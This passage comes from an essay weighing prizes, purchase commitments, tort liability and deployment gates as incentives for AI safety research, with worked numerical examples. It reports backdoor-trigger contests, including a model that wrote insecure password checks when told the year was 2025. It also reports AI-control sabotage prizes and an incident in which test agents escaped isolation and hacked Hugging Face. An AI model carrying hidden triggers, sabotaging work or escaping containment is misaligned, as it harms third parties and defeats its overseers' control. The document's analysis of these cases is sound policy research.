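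It's hard to tell how much effect any of these prizes had. The fundamental problem, as Williams puts it, is estimating what would have happened without the prize, and very few studies have managed that. The famous cases are also mostly successes.

Prizes have another limitation. Kremer and Williams (2010) point out in *Incentivizing Innovation* that prizes have typically paid for demonstrations, which may never become products that people use. They suggest paying only if the invention also passes a market test. A group of American electricity companies tried this in 1992 with a $30 million prize for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on technical merit, but to collect most of the money it had to sell 250,000 of them by 1997. It sold too few, apparently because they were expensive, and Williams reports that it never received the prize.

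A safety prize could easily reward a demonstration of this sort, since a winning technique prevents no harm until developers adopt it. But a market test is less useful here than it was with refrigerators, because it shows whether a product is worth its price to the buyer, and the buyer of an AI system has little reason to pay to protect strangers.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

The largest test of an advance market commitment began in 2007, when five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who all helped design the scheme, review the results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

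The commitment addressed what economists call a hold-up problem. Once a company has built a vaccine factory, buyers can press for a price that never repays the cost of building it. A company that expects this will build a smaller factory, or none. The commitment therefore set the terms before companies built. Suppliers signed ten-year contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the fund added a subsidy to the early doses.

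Kremer and colleagues explain that the subsidy also had to depend on capacity because, with a flat payment per dose, a single supplier could keep its factory small and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly. The designers gave each company a share of the fund equal to the annual supply it promised divided by the projected need of 200 million doses. GSK and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million doses a year, entitling each to 15 per cent of the fund, or 225 million dollars.

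By 2018 nearly half the children in the 73 eligible countries were receiving the full course, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues estimated that the vaccine had saved 700,000 lives. To estimate how many of those were due to the commitment, they compared the vaccine with one for rotavirus, which the same international body bought over a similar period without a commitment. Pneumococcal coverage caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. At the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

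This comparison is suggestive, but Kremer and colleagues concede that they "lack a valid counterfactual". The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked three experts to evaluate the work. One, Joel Tan, tried other diseases for comparison and found that the result held up. Tan still suspected that the paper overstated the health gains, partly because the burden of pneumococcal disease in poor countries had been falling for two decades before the scheme began. The reply was that the calculation also omitted any benefit from speeding up the vaccines' development.

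The more important caveat for AI is that the vaccines for developing countries were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge, and the money mainly encouraged companies to build factories. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, did qualify with a new vaccine in 2019, but it had also received substantial push funding. Another of The Unjournal's reviewers, David Manheim, thought such commitments were of "more limited" use for products still far off. The scheme is fairly good evidence that a purchase commitment can increase the supply of something engineers already know how to make, but it provides little evidence about whether one can bring about a discovery.

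### Hardware for checking how compute is used

Plan A is a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to slow AI development and check each other's compliance. One of its measures would convert data centres so that they could run finished models but not train new ones. Delaney considers several targets for AI safety prizes and thinks this one is the most promising.

The conversion relies on the fact that chips training a large model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while a model answering questions mostly takes in and sends out text. Suppose a device limits each rack of chips to 10 megabytes a second. At one byte per parameter, one set of updates to a trillion-parameter model would take more than a day to leave the rack, but ordinary answers would barely be affected.

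Engineers can write a specification for such a device because they can measure what matters: the data rate, the slowdown in normal use, the cost, and the resistance to tampering. Delaney suggests either a prize for a working prototype or an advance market commitment for a set number of devices. Somebody will try to get round the device, and methods already exist for training with infrequent exchanges of data, so a sensible prize would pay a second team to attack each entry.

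The technology seems close, though perhaps not close enough for a purchase commitment alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* puts it one to two years away, and its author has recommended grants to groups working on it. According to *Fides*, an open-source test version of one checking system, the hardware firm Amodo Design found that only 4 of 17 necessary lines of engineering work were active and 6 had not started. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic open questions, such as whether an optical signal needs amplifying after a device splits off a copy for inspection, and calls for a demonstration of the conversion first.

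*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) finds, in a formal model, that the best design for a distant product differs markedly from the best one for a product near the market. A prototype prize followed by a purchase commitment would suit this hardware at its current stage. The funder would probably have to buy the devices outright, because no data centre operator wants equipment that stops it from training models. The purchase would reduce harm only if governments later agreed to install the devices.

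### Finding a planted trigger

A model can behave normally until it meets a particular input, called a trigger, and then act very differently. Finding triggers suits a prize because the organisers can plant one and will recognise the right answer at once. Early in 2026, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered 50,000 dollars for finding triggers in three models. Contestants had the complete models, each with 671 billion parameters, and a smaller one for practice. The organisers used 20,000 hours of chip time to plant the triggers, according to zxsimon in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*.

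According to Jane Street's summary, which tushard reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, three people fully solved the contest's first model and nobody fully solved the other two. The first model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid, and the model responded by working out the next board.

tushard, who was a contestant, found something else in that model. When asked for a function to check logins, it normally wrote one that scrambled the password before looking it up. If the instructions began by stating that the year was 2025, it compared passwords as plain text, which is an elementary security flaw. With 2026 it went back to scrambling them. This was not the planted trigger, so it didn't count. The result shows both why a planted answer is so convenient and what it misses. The judges could settle every entry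 without argument, but they had no way to reward a contestant for a flaw they hadn't put there, and flaws that nobody planted are the ones a safety inspector most needs to find.

A planted answer also requires trust in the organiser, who could change it after seeing the entries. In Vulcora's *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, contestants have to find which of seven small models carries a live trigger. The organisers published a cryptographic fingerprint of the answer before the contest opened, and they can't later match it to a different answer.

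Delaney sees a similar opportunity in AI control, the study of how to safely use a model that may be working against its operators. A prize could go to the first team whose weak supervising model reliably catches sabotage by a stronger one within a fixed compute budget. In interpretability, Delaney worries that a specification might go out of date within a year, as researchers abandon the methods it assumes. Kremer and colleagues raise the same concern about vaccines, noting that a good malaria vaccine would be useless if genetic engineers had already wiped out the mosquitoes.

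### A grand prize for solving alignment

At the other extreme is a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment outright. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify the solution in enough detail. The funder would have to rely on a varied panel of safety researchers agreeing with great confidence that someone had solved the problem. Progress will probably also come in many small steps, which a single prize at the end would reward badly.

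The research group Rethink Priorities reached much the same view in a quick 2022 investigation. Its author was mildly enthusiastic about a large prize but thought the main obstacle was the lack of a good question. Outsiders might not spend years on a problem if winning depended on five alignment researchers liking the answer. The author roughly guessed that a reasonably successful prize would attract 175,000 hours of research, or about $5,700 an hour for a billion-dollar prize. A $100 million prize might attract nearly as many hours at a tenth of the cost. These figures rest on about 16 hours' work and a comparison with the Millennium Prizes in mathematics that the author later doubted, but they suggest that the size of the prize matters less than the question.

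Arbel's certificate for AI services has a similar problem. It would cover properties such as resistance to deception and the interpretability of a model's reasoning. No comprehensive standard exists for these properties, so Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year. Companies would have good reason to lobby over those requirements. Kremer and colleagues warn that vaccine makers may press for specifications that suit their own products and exclude their rivals'. If every large AI developer already meets the standard, the credit does not change their research.

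A strict certificate could be powerful, though, because the credit applies to everything the developer sells. In the three-project example, suppose only A earns the certificate and the developer captures the whole 10 per cent credit as higher revenue. The developer will choose A over C if its existing sales are worth more than 29. A newcomer with sales of 10 will still choose C. If B also earns the certificate, both developers will prefer B to A because B leaves them with more to sell.

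### Secrecy, duplicated work and money up front

Researchers competing for a prize have a reason to hide their early results, tools and failures, which Delaney regards as a serious drawback in fields that depend on open science. Several teams may also pay to do the same work. Suppose four developers give up project C to build the inspection tool in A, and only the first tool adds to safety. Together they produce 3 units of safety and 4 of capability, worth 5 to society, whereas four runs of C would have been worth 8. People other than the developers still do much better, gaining 1 instead of losing 8, but the developers forgo a lot of useful work.

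Delaney's remedy is to give smaller prizes along the way for partial results, or for promising ideas that failed, on condition that the winners share what they learned. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports an example from an AI capability contest, in which the organisers paid three teams partway through and described their methods. One team had found that hand-crafted tools made its model perform worse, which could save its rivals from repeating the effort.

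Teams also have to pay salaries while they work towards a prize that may be five years away. Large companies can wait that long for the money, but a university group or a new firm may not be able to. Delaney recommends combining push and pull funding, with a grant for the attempt and a prize for success. Investors could also back a team in return for part of its winnings. Teams and investors would need to believe that the prize money will still be there, so Delaney wants a reputable institution with little risk of bankruptcy to hold it.

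Delaney also argues that delay benefits the funder, because a philanthropist whose investments are growing fast could more than double the money before paying it out. One reply to the essay points out that delay has this benefit only if the funder expects higher returns than the researchers do. If everybody can double their money in a year, a prize of £2 million next year is worth no more to a researcher than £1 million today.

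### Capability gains on the way to a prize

A safety prize does not discourage capabilities research, even if it measures safety perfectly. Rethink Priorities listed "accidentally incentivizing capabilities research" among the risks of a large alignment prize. It proposed remedies for most of the other risks but wrote "Not sure" for this one.

A second inspection tool might produce the same 3 units of safety as project A but 8 units of capability, perhaps because its method also makes models cheaper to train. Both tools earn the same prize, so the developer prefers the second however large the prize is. Society also prefers it at the example's figure of 0.5 of harm per unit of capability. If the harm were 1.5 per unit, A would still be worth 2.5 to society, but the second tool would be worth −1, and the funder would still pay the full prize for it.

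The prize also doesn't stop a developer from expanding. At *p* = 2 the three projects earn 7, 5 and 4. If a unit of compute costs 3 and the developer can buy as much as it likes, it will run all of them. Only A is worth that cost to society. A benefits other people by 2.5, but B and C together harm them by the same amount. The developer would have run C without any prize, and will keep running it until it has to pay for some of the harm.

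## The case for liability

Liability makes a developer pay for some of the harm its systems do by letting injured people recover their losses from whoever caused them. The relevant law is mostly tort law, the part of civil law that deals with injuries outside a contract. Because payment depends on harm, a court has to establish what happened and who is responsible, but it doesn't have to decide whether any of the developer's research was safety research. A project that makes a system less dangerous lowers the developer's expected payments, even if the developer classified it as capability research. An expensive alignment programme that achieves nothing does not lower them.

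### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under negligence, the default rule in the United States, everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and anyone who causes harm by failing in that duty has to pay for it (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). Judges and juries decide what care was reasonable by looking at earlier cases, expert opinion, statutes and industry practice. If a company ignores safety practices its competitors follow, that is usually strong evidence against it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force for this reason.

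Under strict liability, whoever causes harm must pay for it even if they took reasonable care. It applies to activities that courts consider abnormally dangerous. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from somebody's dynamite. Building the most advanced AI might qualify, since few companies do it and the risks could be unusually large. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that courts rarely add new activities to this category, and that they typically stop applying the rule to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it.

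Product liability covers manufacturers. People often call it strict, but it mixes strict rules with others that resemble negligence, and the mix varies by state. Most American courts that have considered the question have declined to treat software as a product unless it is built into a physical product.

Suppose a model escapes from a test and damages a stranger's computers. Under negligence, the stranger has to show that the developer's precautions were inadequate, while under strict liability the stranger only has to show that the model did the damage. Product liability may not help, because the developer hasn't yet sold the model to anyone.

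### What the developer chooses when it pays for harm

In the three-project example, let *q* be the share of harm the developer expects to pay for. Project A, the inspection tool, removes 3 units of harm and adds 0.5, so it cuts the developer's expected bill by 2.5*q*. Projects B and C raise the bill by 0.5*q* and 2*q*.

| Project | Developer's gain | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 2/3 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
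| A: inspection tool | 1 + 2.5*q* | 1 | 2.25 | 2.67 | 3.5 |
| B: better training feedback | 3 − 0.5*q* | 3 | 2.75 | 2.67 | 2.5 |
| C: larger training run | 4 − 2*q* | 4 | 3 | 2.67 | 2 |

The developer still prefers C when its liability is below two-thirds, but switches to A above that. At full liability, its gain from each project equals the project's value to society. Liability then replaces both the tax on capability and the subsidy for safety, and nobody has to measure capability or safety in advance.

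Liability also deals with the weakness of prizes, which leave the developer free to expand its harmful projects. When the developer can buy unlimited compute at 3 a unit, full liability leads it to run only project A.

Two-thirds is a high threshold, though. If victims trace the harm to the developer in 80 per cent of cases, and courts award 80 per cent of the loss, *q* is 0.64 and the developer stays with C. Tracing may often be harder than that. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Other harms, such as interference in an election, are hard to treat as an injury for which one person can sue. And no company can pay in full for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns.

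### Centrepiece or stopgap

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) makes the most ambitious case for liability. Weil sees the externality as the core problem of AI policy, and liability as a better remedy for it than a corrective tax. A tax works best for carbon dioxide because economists can estimate the damage from a tonne of emissions fairly well, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. Weil expects the opposite pattern for AI. The risk that a given training run adds is hard to estimate, so a tax would be hard to set, but when an AI system causes harm, investigators will often be able to trace it to the system and the company behind it.

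Weil also argues that liability makes better use of what developers know. A regulator can require companies to adopt established safety practices, but no established practices make an arbitrarily capable system safe, and regulators are badly placed to order a company to discover them. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its systems cause has a reason to look for such practices, and can stop spending when further precautions cost more than the harm they prevent.

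Van der Merwe and colleagues give liability a smaller role. They want it to fill the gap until governments adopt proper regulation, and to support that regulation afterwards. They value liability because courts can respond to new facts case by case, and because an industry may find it harder to capture many courts than one agency. But if they had to choose, they would probably choose regulation. Causation is hard to prove, and they stress that courts produce new rules slowly, because tort cases can take years or even decades to reach judgment and most viable claims settle first.

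They also object that liability's effect depends on the developer's own estimate of the danger, so the companies that go ahead fastest may be those that most underestimate it. In the three-project example, a developer that faces full liability but thinks its systems are half as dangerous as they are will behave as if *q* were 0.5, and choose C. Weil's remedy is compulsory insurance, because an insurer would judge the risk more cautiously.

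Weil has a good reply to the concern about delay. Companies respond to the damages they expect, so a legislature could announce strict liability now without waiting for judges to develop it. Weil also points out that a regulator has to estimate the same risks as a jury, and has to do so before a specific failure has occurred. This is persuasive about timing but somewhat less so about expertise, because many of the people best qualified to testify have close ties to the companies, as van der Merwe and colleagues note.

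Courts can also get cases wrong, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, show how unpredictable rulings can discourage companies from entering a market or innovating. If an activity benefits society more than it benefits the company, it may be better to set safety standards in advance and, in some situations, to protect companies that meet them from lawsuits. Weil would keep liability and reward the wider benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. This is tidier in theory, but it brings back the problem of deciding what to subsidise.

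The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Weil accepts that some risks need direct regulation, and van der Merwe and colleagues accept that liability could encourage companies to go beyond what regulators require. One of those colleagues has since become more critical of liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls it "not only inadequate" but in certain respects "actively perverse", and considers advance regulation urgent. The perverse effects concern what developers choose to find out.

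### Liability against taxes and bans

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans uses a formal model to compare liability with other policies. Scientists divide their effort between two versions of a new technology, and businesses choose which version to use. Either version may turn out to be harmful, and the only way to find out is to use it. In the main case, a harmful version is not worth using after one improvement but is worth using after two, because the second improvement increases the benefits without increasing the harm.

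Gans then considers a government that can act in advance only against a version it already knows to be harmful. It can ban research on that version, ban its use, or tax its use by the amount of the harm. Or it can wait and make those responsible pay for any harm that occurs, up to the amount they earned. Liability does at least as well as the tax, the tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on research always does worst.

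The research ban ranks last because businesses can keep using the existing harmful version. A ban on use stops that and also ends research on that version, since nobody could sell the results. The tax still allows a harmful version to improve enough to justify its damage.

A made-up example shows why liability can work better than the tax. Suppose each improvement adds 10 to a technology's value, and a harmful version does 12 of damage. The first version is known to be harmful and has had two improvements, so it is worth 20 − 12, or 8. The second has had one improvement and has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful, so it is worth 10 − 4.8, or 5.2 on average. A business that pays tax only on known harm compares 8 with 10 and picks the second version, the worse choice. Under liability, the business has a 40 per cent chance of losing the 10 it would earn from the second version, so it expects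 to earn 6 from it and picks the first, which earns 8.

A penalty based on what actually happens can discourage people from taking unknown risks as well as known ones. But Gans's result depends on the size of the harm. If the harm is so large that even two improvements can't justify it, the case for a ban becomes stronger. Gans also calls it relatively optimistic to assume that a government can impose such liability.

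The model has a more basic limitation for entangled research. A scientist improves one version or the other, as in the model of clean and dirty energy, and research can't make a harmful version less harmful. Gans therefore gives a reason to prefer liability when the choice is between technologies, but doesn't test whether liability would lead a developer to choose A over B.

### When the research also protects other companies' users

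The example has so far assumed that the developer of A would have been liable for all the harm A prevents. But research results spread, so suppose half the safety benefit of each project comes from making rivals' systems safer. That half reduces the rivals' liability, not the developer's. At full liability, A now earns the developer 1 + 1.5 − 0.5, B earns 3 + 0.5 − 1.5, and C earns 4 − 2, so each project earns 2.

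| Project | Value to society | Developer's gain at full liability, no spillover | Half the safety benefit goes to rivals' systems | Half the benefit and half the harm come through rivals' systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: inspection tool | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| B: better training feedback | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.75 |
| C: larger training run | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Liability no longer steers the developer towards A. With full liability the developer has no reason to prefer any project, and with anything less it goes back to C. More generally, if a fraction *k* of the safety benefit stays with the developer's own systems, it chooses A only when *q* is greater than 1 ÷ (*k* + 0.5). If three-quarters of the benefit stays, the developer must pay for more than 80 per cent of the harm before it chooses A. Even full liability isn't enough if less than half stays.

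The last column shows an even worse case, in which capability also spreads and the developer doesn't pay for what rivals do with it. In a hypothetical example from Weil, Meta releases a model openly, Chinese companies learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by taking less care and releases a system that hurts someone. No court would plausibly hold Meta liable. If half the harm from capability reaches the public through rivals in this way, the developer ranks the projects C, B, A under full liability, just as it did with no liability.

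People who say liability encourages safety tend to conflate precaution with research that anyone can use once somebody has done it. Liability rewards precautions well, such as securing a test environment, monitoring an AI agent, or delaying a release, because most of the benefit stays with the company that pays for them. It under-rewards the research, and the shortfall grows with the result's usefulness to everybody else.

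Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, lists these spillovers and the large upfront costs of safety research among the reasons to expect AI developers to do too little of it. Weil also accepts that safety research is partly a public good, meaning that others can benefit from it without paying.

Selling the research could recover some of the loss. Rivals that also face liability would pay for a tool that lowers their liability bills. If the developer of A could charge them the full amount they save, its gain at full liability would return to 3.5. This might work for licensed software, but it is much less likely to work for an idea that rivals can copy from a published paper, such as a way of recognising deceptive reasoning. The developer could keep the idea secret, but then other developers' users would not benefit.

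Weil proposes prizes and other subsidies for this part of the problem, which work fairly well alongside liability. If *q* is 0.8 and half the safety benefit goes to rivals' systems, the developer would earn 1.8 from A, 2.2 from B and 2.4 from C. A prize of more than 0.4 for each unit of safety that reaches rivals would make A the best choice. Without liability, the prize would have to exceed 2. Someone would still have to measure the spillover, so the combination loses part of liability's original advantage.

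### Research that nobody was negligent for omitting

All this arithmetic assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing, even if its system causes harm. If it runs C with the usual precautions, it earns the full 4.

If the inspection tool in A doesn't exist, an injured person suing for negligence would have to argue that reasonable care included inventing it. The court would have no established practice to compare the developer's conduct with. Weil thinks only strict liability encourages developers to look for new ways of reducing risk, since negligence requires only well-established ones.

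Negligence law encourages companies to adopt inventions more than it encourages them to invent. Once several developers use an inspection tool and can show that it works, any company that leaves it out will struggle to defend that decision in court. Wider adoption could be a considerable benefit. But the first developer to build the tool also raises the standard it will be held to, which slightly discourages building it.

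Negligence liability may also discourage developers from finding out how dangerous their systems are. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that a company will investigate less, or write less down, because its records could later help someone prove negligence. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. Much safety research consists of this kind of investigation, so negligence liability could reduce safety research even while it improves everyday precautions.

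Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could reduce the problem by requiring companies to investigate and document risks, by treating that work as evidence of care, or by using strict liability for certain kinds of risk. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes whether or not it knew about the danger.

### What liability did to innovation elsewhere

There is some evidence from other industries on whether liability leads companies to innovate more or less. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared American manufacturers with different expected liability costs. Higher costs were associated with more innovation at low and moderate levels, but with less at very high levels. At the average level, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by about 15 per cent, with a stronger effect on product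 research than on research into manufacturing processes.

This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of liability. But manufacturers with high liability costs differ from others in many ways, so the comparison can't fully isolate the cause. A rise in total research also doesn't show that the products became safer. A new design can improve both safety and performance, so the two are hard to separate, as they are in AI research.

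Galasso and Luo discuss liability and innovation in AI in *Punishing Robots* (2019), and have measured the effects of liability on innovation in medicine. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) compares medical device patenting before and after some American states limited what patients could win from doctors and hospitals, in those states and in states without such limits. Patenting fell by about 14 per cent where states reduced liability, and the effect was strongest in fields where patients sued most often. A likely explanation is that doctors with less to fear from lawsuits are less interested in buying devices that help them avoid being sued.

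The same researchers found the opposite effect for implants. Around 1990, jaw implants made by Vitek, a small company, began to fail, and Vitek went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in the implants. DuPont won the great majority of the cases, but its sales to implant makers were tiny compared with the cost of the litigation, so it stopped supplying material for permanent implants. Other suppliers also withdrew. Galasso and Luo found that implant patenting fell by roughly a third relative to patenting for other medical devices. Patenting by the suppliers did not change significantly.

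These results are compatible, because liability encouraged invention when it fell on people who could buy safer equipment and discouraged it when it fell on a supplier that had little control over the final product and little to lose by leaving the market. This favours placing liability on the companies that build and deploy AI systems, and being more cautious about placing it on those that supply chips or general-purpose software.

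A third study by Galasso and Luo, *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), comes closest to addressing the direction of research. In late 2009, news reports revealed that some hospitals had exposed patients to excessive radiation during CT scans. Afterwards, inventors produced more dose-reducing technology, compared with other kinds of device. The cause was greater awareness of the risk, and liability was at most part of that cause, but the study shows that research can move towards safety when buyers start to care about it. Hospitals buy scanners and answer to the patients they scan, whereas many potential victims of AI have no such connection to its customers.

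### The law in December 2026

The European Union has moved furthest towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

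Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it gives a hacked company no remedy. By default, manufacturers have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. Where it applies, it leaves much of the same gap as negligence law, because developers aren't liable for dangers that nobody knew how to detect.

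A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, partly by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

American legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting liability for AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. Senator Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers from some lawsuits over professional use of their systems if they published certain information about those systems. A 2025 bill in Rhode Island would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the system. California passed a narrower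 measure, AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. It bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Meanwhile, states are suing under existing law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June 2026 over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. The claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT.

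The case closest to the concerns of safety researchers began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities in a supposedly isolated environment. They escaped and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of them only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had used a very similar case, a computer worm that escapes from a developer's test, to illustrate how a company might be negligent.

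Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that Hugging Face's chief executive instead asked OpenAI to release full records of what the agents did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build cyber defences. Both would produce knowledge that other people could use, unlike an ordinary award of damages. OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July.

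Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face hack, alleging that about 700 AI agents took part (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The nonprofit wants a court order to prevent further hacking, and OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

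California followed with a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

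Most of these allegations concern containment, monitoring, and following the company's own policies. If California wins, other developers will have a strong reason to improve all three precautions. The effect on research is harder to predict. The complaint cites OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that it knew of the danger, and Boone reports that the state also relies on a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that publishing such research is risky. But the state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide detailed information about its incidents, so withholding information is legally risky too.

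The remedies also differ from the payment for harm that Weil has in mind. California is seeking civil penalties and the profits from practices it considers dangerous, and neither amount necessarily matches the harm to other people. It also wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates. A judge who agrees will have to decide which safeguards OpenAI needs in future tests, much as a regulator would.

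## The case for allowing deployment only after safety is shown

A deployment gate is a rule that a developer may release or use an AI system only after showing that it is safe enough. This puts all the developer's revenue from the system at stake before deployment, whereas courts consider a system's safety after it has hurt someone. As with prizes and liability, officials don't have to classify any research. They or their assessors examine the system, and if it isn't safe enough, the developer earns nothing from it until research of some kind makes it so.

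### What it takes to pass

In the three-project example, suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and may sell nothing until its projects have produced 90 units of safety. Without the rule, it would put everything into project C, the larger training run, and make 400 units of capability. With the rule, it can put 30 units of compute into A, the inspection tool, which yields the 90 units of safety and 30 of capability. The other 70 go into C and yield 280 more units of capability. The developer then has 310 units of capability to sell.

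The developer could reach the same totals with 90 units of compute in B and 10 in C. In this example, gaining a unit of safety means giving up one unit of capability by either route, so the developer no longer has the reason to prefer B that it had under a category subsidy. If the requirement is above 100, B can't meet it alone and the developer has to run some of A.

| Safety required | Capability the developer can still make | Effect on others | Value to society |
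|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | −200 | 200 |
| 90 | 310 | −65 | 245 |
| 200 | 200 | +100 | 300 |
| 300 | 100 | +250 | 350 |

The developer has no reason to supply a 91st unit of safety, because it would give up a unit of capability and gain nothing. A prize that pays by the unit would reward that unit, but under a gate, as with a threshold prize, officials get roughly the number of units they require. Uncertainty about passing gives the developer a little more incentive. If it isn't sure of passing, it stands to lose 310, so another unit of safety is worth adding if it raises the chance of passing by about a third of a percentage point.

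A gate also doesn't pay for the work it requires. If compute costs 3 a unit, the developer breaks even at a requirement of 100 units and would rather shut down than meet a higher one, so a government that wanted 200 units would have to add a subsidy.

### Certification compared with paying for safety research

A government can pay developers that reach a safety threshold, or penalise those that don't, instead of forbidding sales below it. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, by Jensen, Trager and Emery-Xu, compares both policies with a subsidy that companies can spend only on safety research. In the paper's model, companies race to be first to develop advanced AI and divide their resources between safety and performance. An outside auditor certifies the companies that will meet a set level of safety. Companies that pass receive a subsidy on all their spending under one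 policy, and companies that fail pay a penalty under the other.

All of these policies promote safety better than cheap compute that companies can use as they like. But tying the subsidy or the penalty to certification can be much more effective than subsidising safety research, both in cost and in the safety gained. Certification also avoids a problem that Jensen found in earlier work, where support for a slightly more careful developer could make everyone less safe. A company qualifies based on how safe it will be after receiving the money, so it can't take the subsidy and then relax its safety efforts.

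The three-project example shows one reason for this result. A category subsidy large enough to change the developer's choice moves all 100 units of compute into B and yields 100 units of safety. A larger subsidy yields no more safety. If the government instead pays for certification, it can require 200 units of safety, as long as the payment exceeds the 200 units of capability the developer gives up. A penalty of the same size would also yield 200 units of safety, and the government would pay nothing.

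The model makes certification easier than it would be in practice, though. It treats safety and performance as separate kinds of research, and the auditor certifies companies based on their spending plans. When one project can serve both purposes, the auditor has to predict what each project will achieve, which is the same difficulty a grants office has. An assessor can judge a finished system more easily, but by then the developer has already built it.

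### Release, internal use and training

Most proposals would require developers to show that a model is safe before public release, because that is when customers and criminals get access and because officials can easily see whether a product is on sale. But a developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, including to help build the next one. The attack on Hugging Face in July came from a test inside OpenAI, which a rule about public release would not have covered.

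A restriction on internal use would cover more of the danger, but it requires inspectors inside the company. AI Futures Project suggests a version that needs no safety test. Companies could use a model in their own AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The public would then get new models before the developers' research teams did, and it would take longer for models to become able to sabotage research or train their successors to share their aims. Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, which the group thinks is feasible with some practice. Ideally the rule would exempt safety research, but that would bring back the classification problem.

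A gate could also come before training. This gives the best protection against a model being stolen or escaping during development, but there is no model to test yet, so the developer can offer only predictions based on smaller models and its planned safeguards.

### Tests, safety cases and risk ceilings

The simplest requirement is to pass a fixed test. Everyone knows the pass mark in advance, and officials have little room to favour one company. But the requirement stays the same while the systems change. In the example, a developer that has already produced its 90 units of safety could buy another 100 units of compute, put them all into C, and do 200 more units of harm without failing the test.

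A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A developer might argue that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, because specialists tried to get such help and failed. It might add that a filter would block most dangerous requests even if the specialists had missed something. Reviewers look for the weakest step in the argument. The developer can use any convincing evidence, including evidence from methods that didn't exist when officials wrote the rule, so a new inspection tool is useful as soon as it works. But the result depends heavily on how good the reviewers are.

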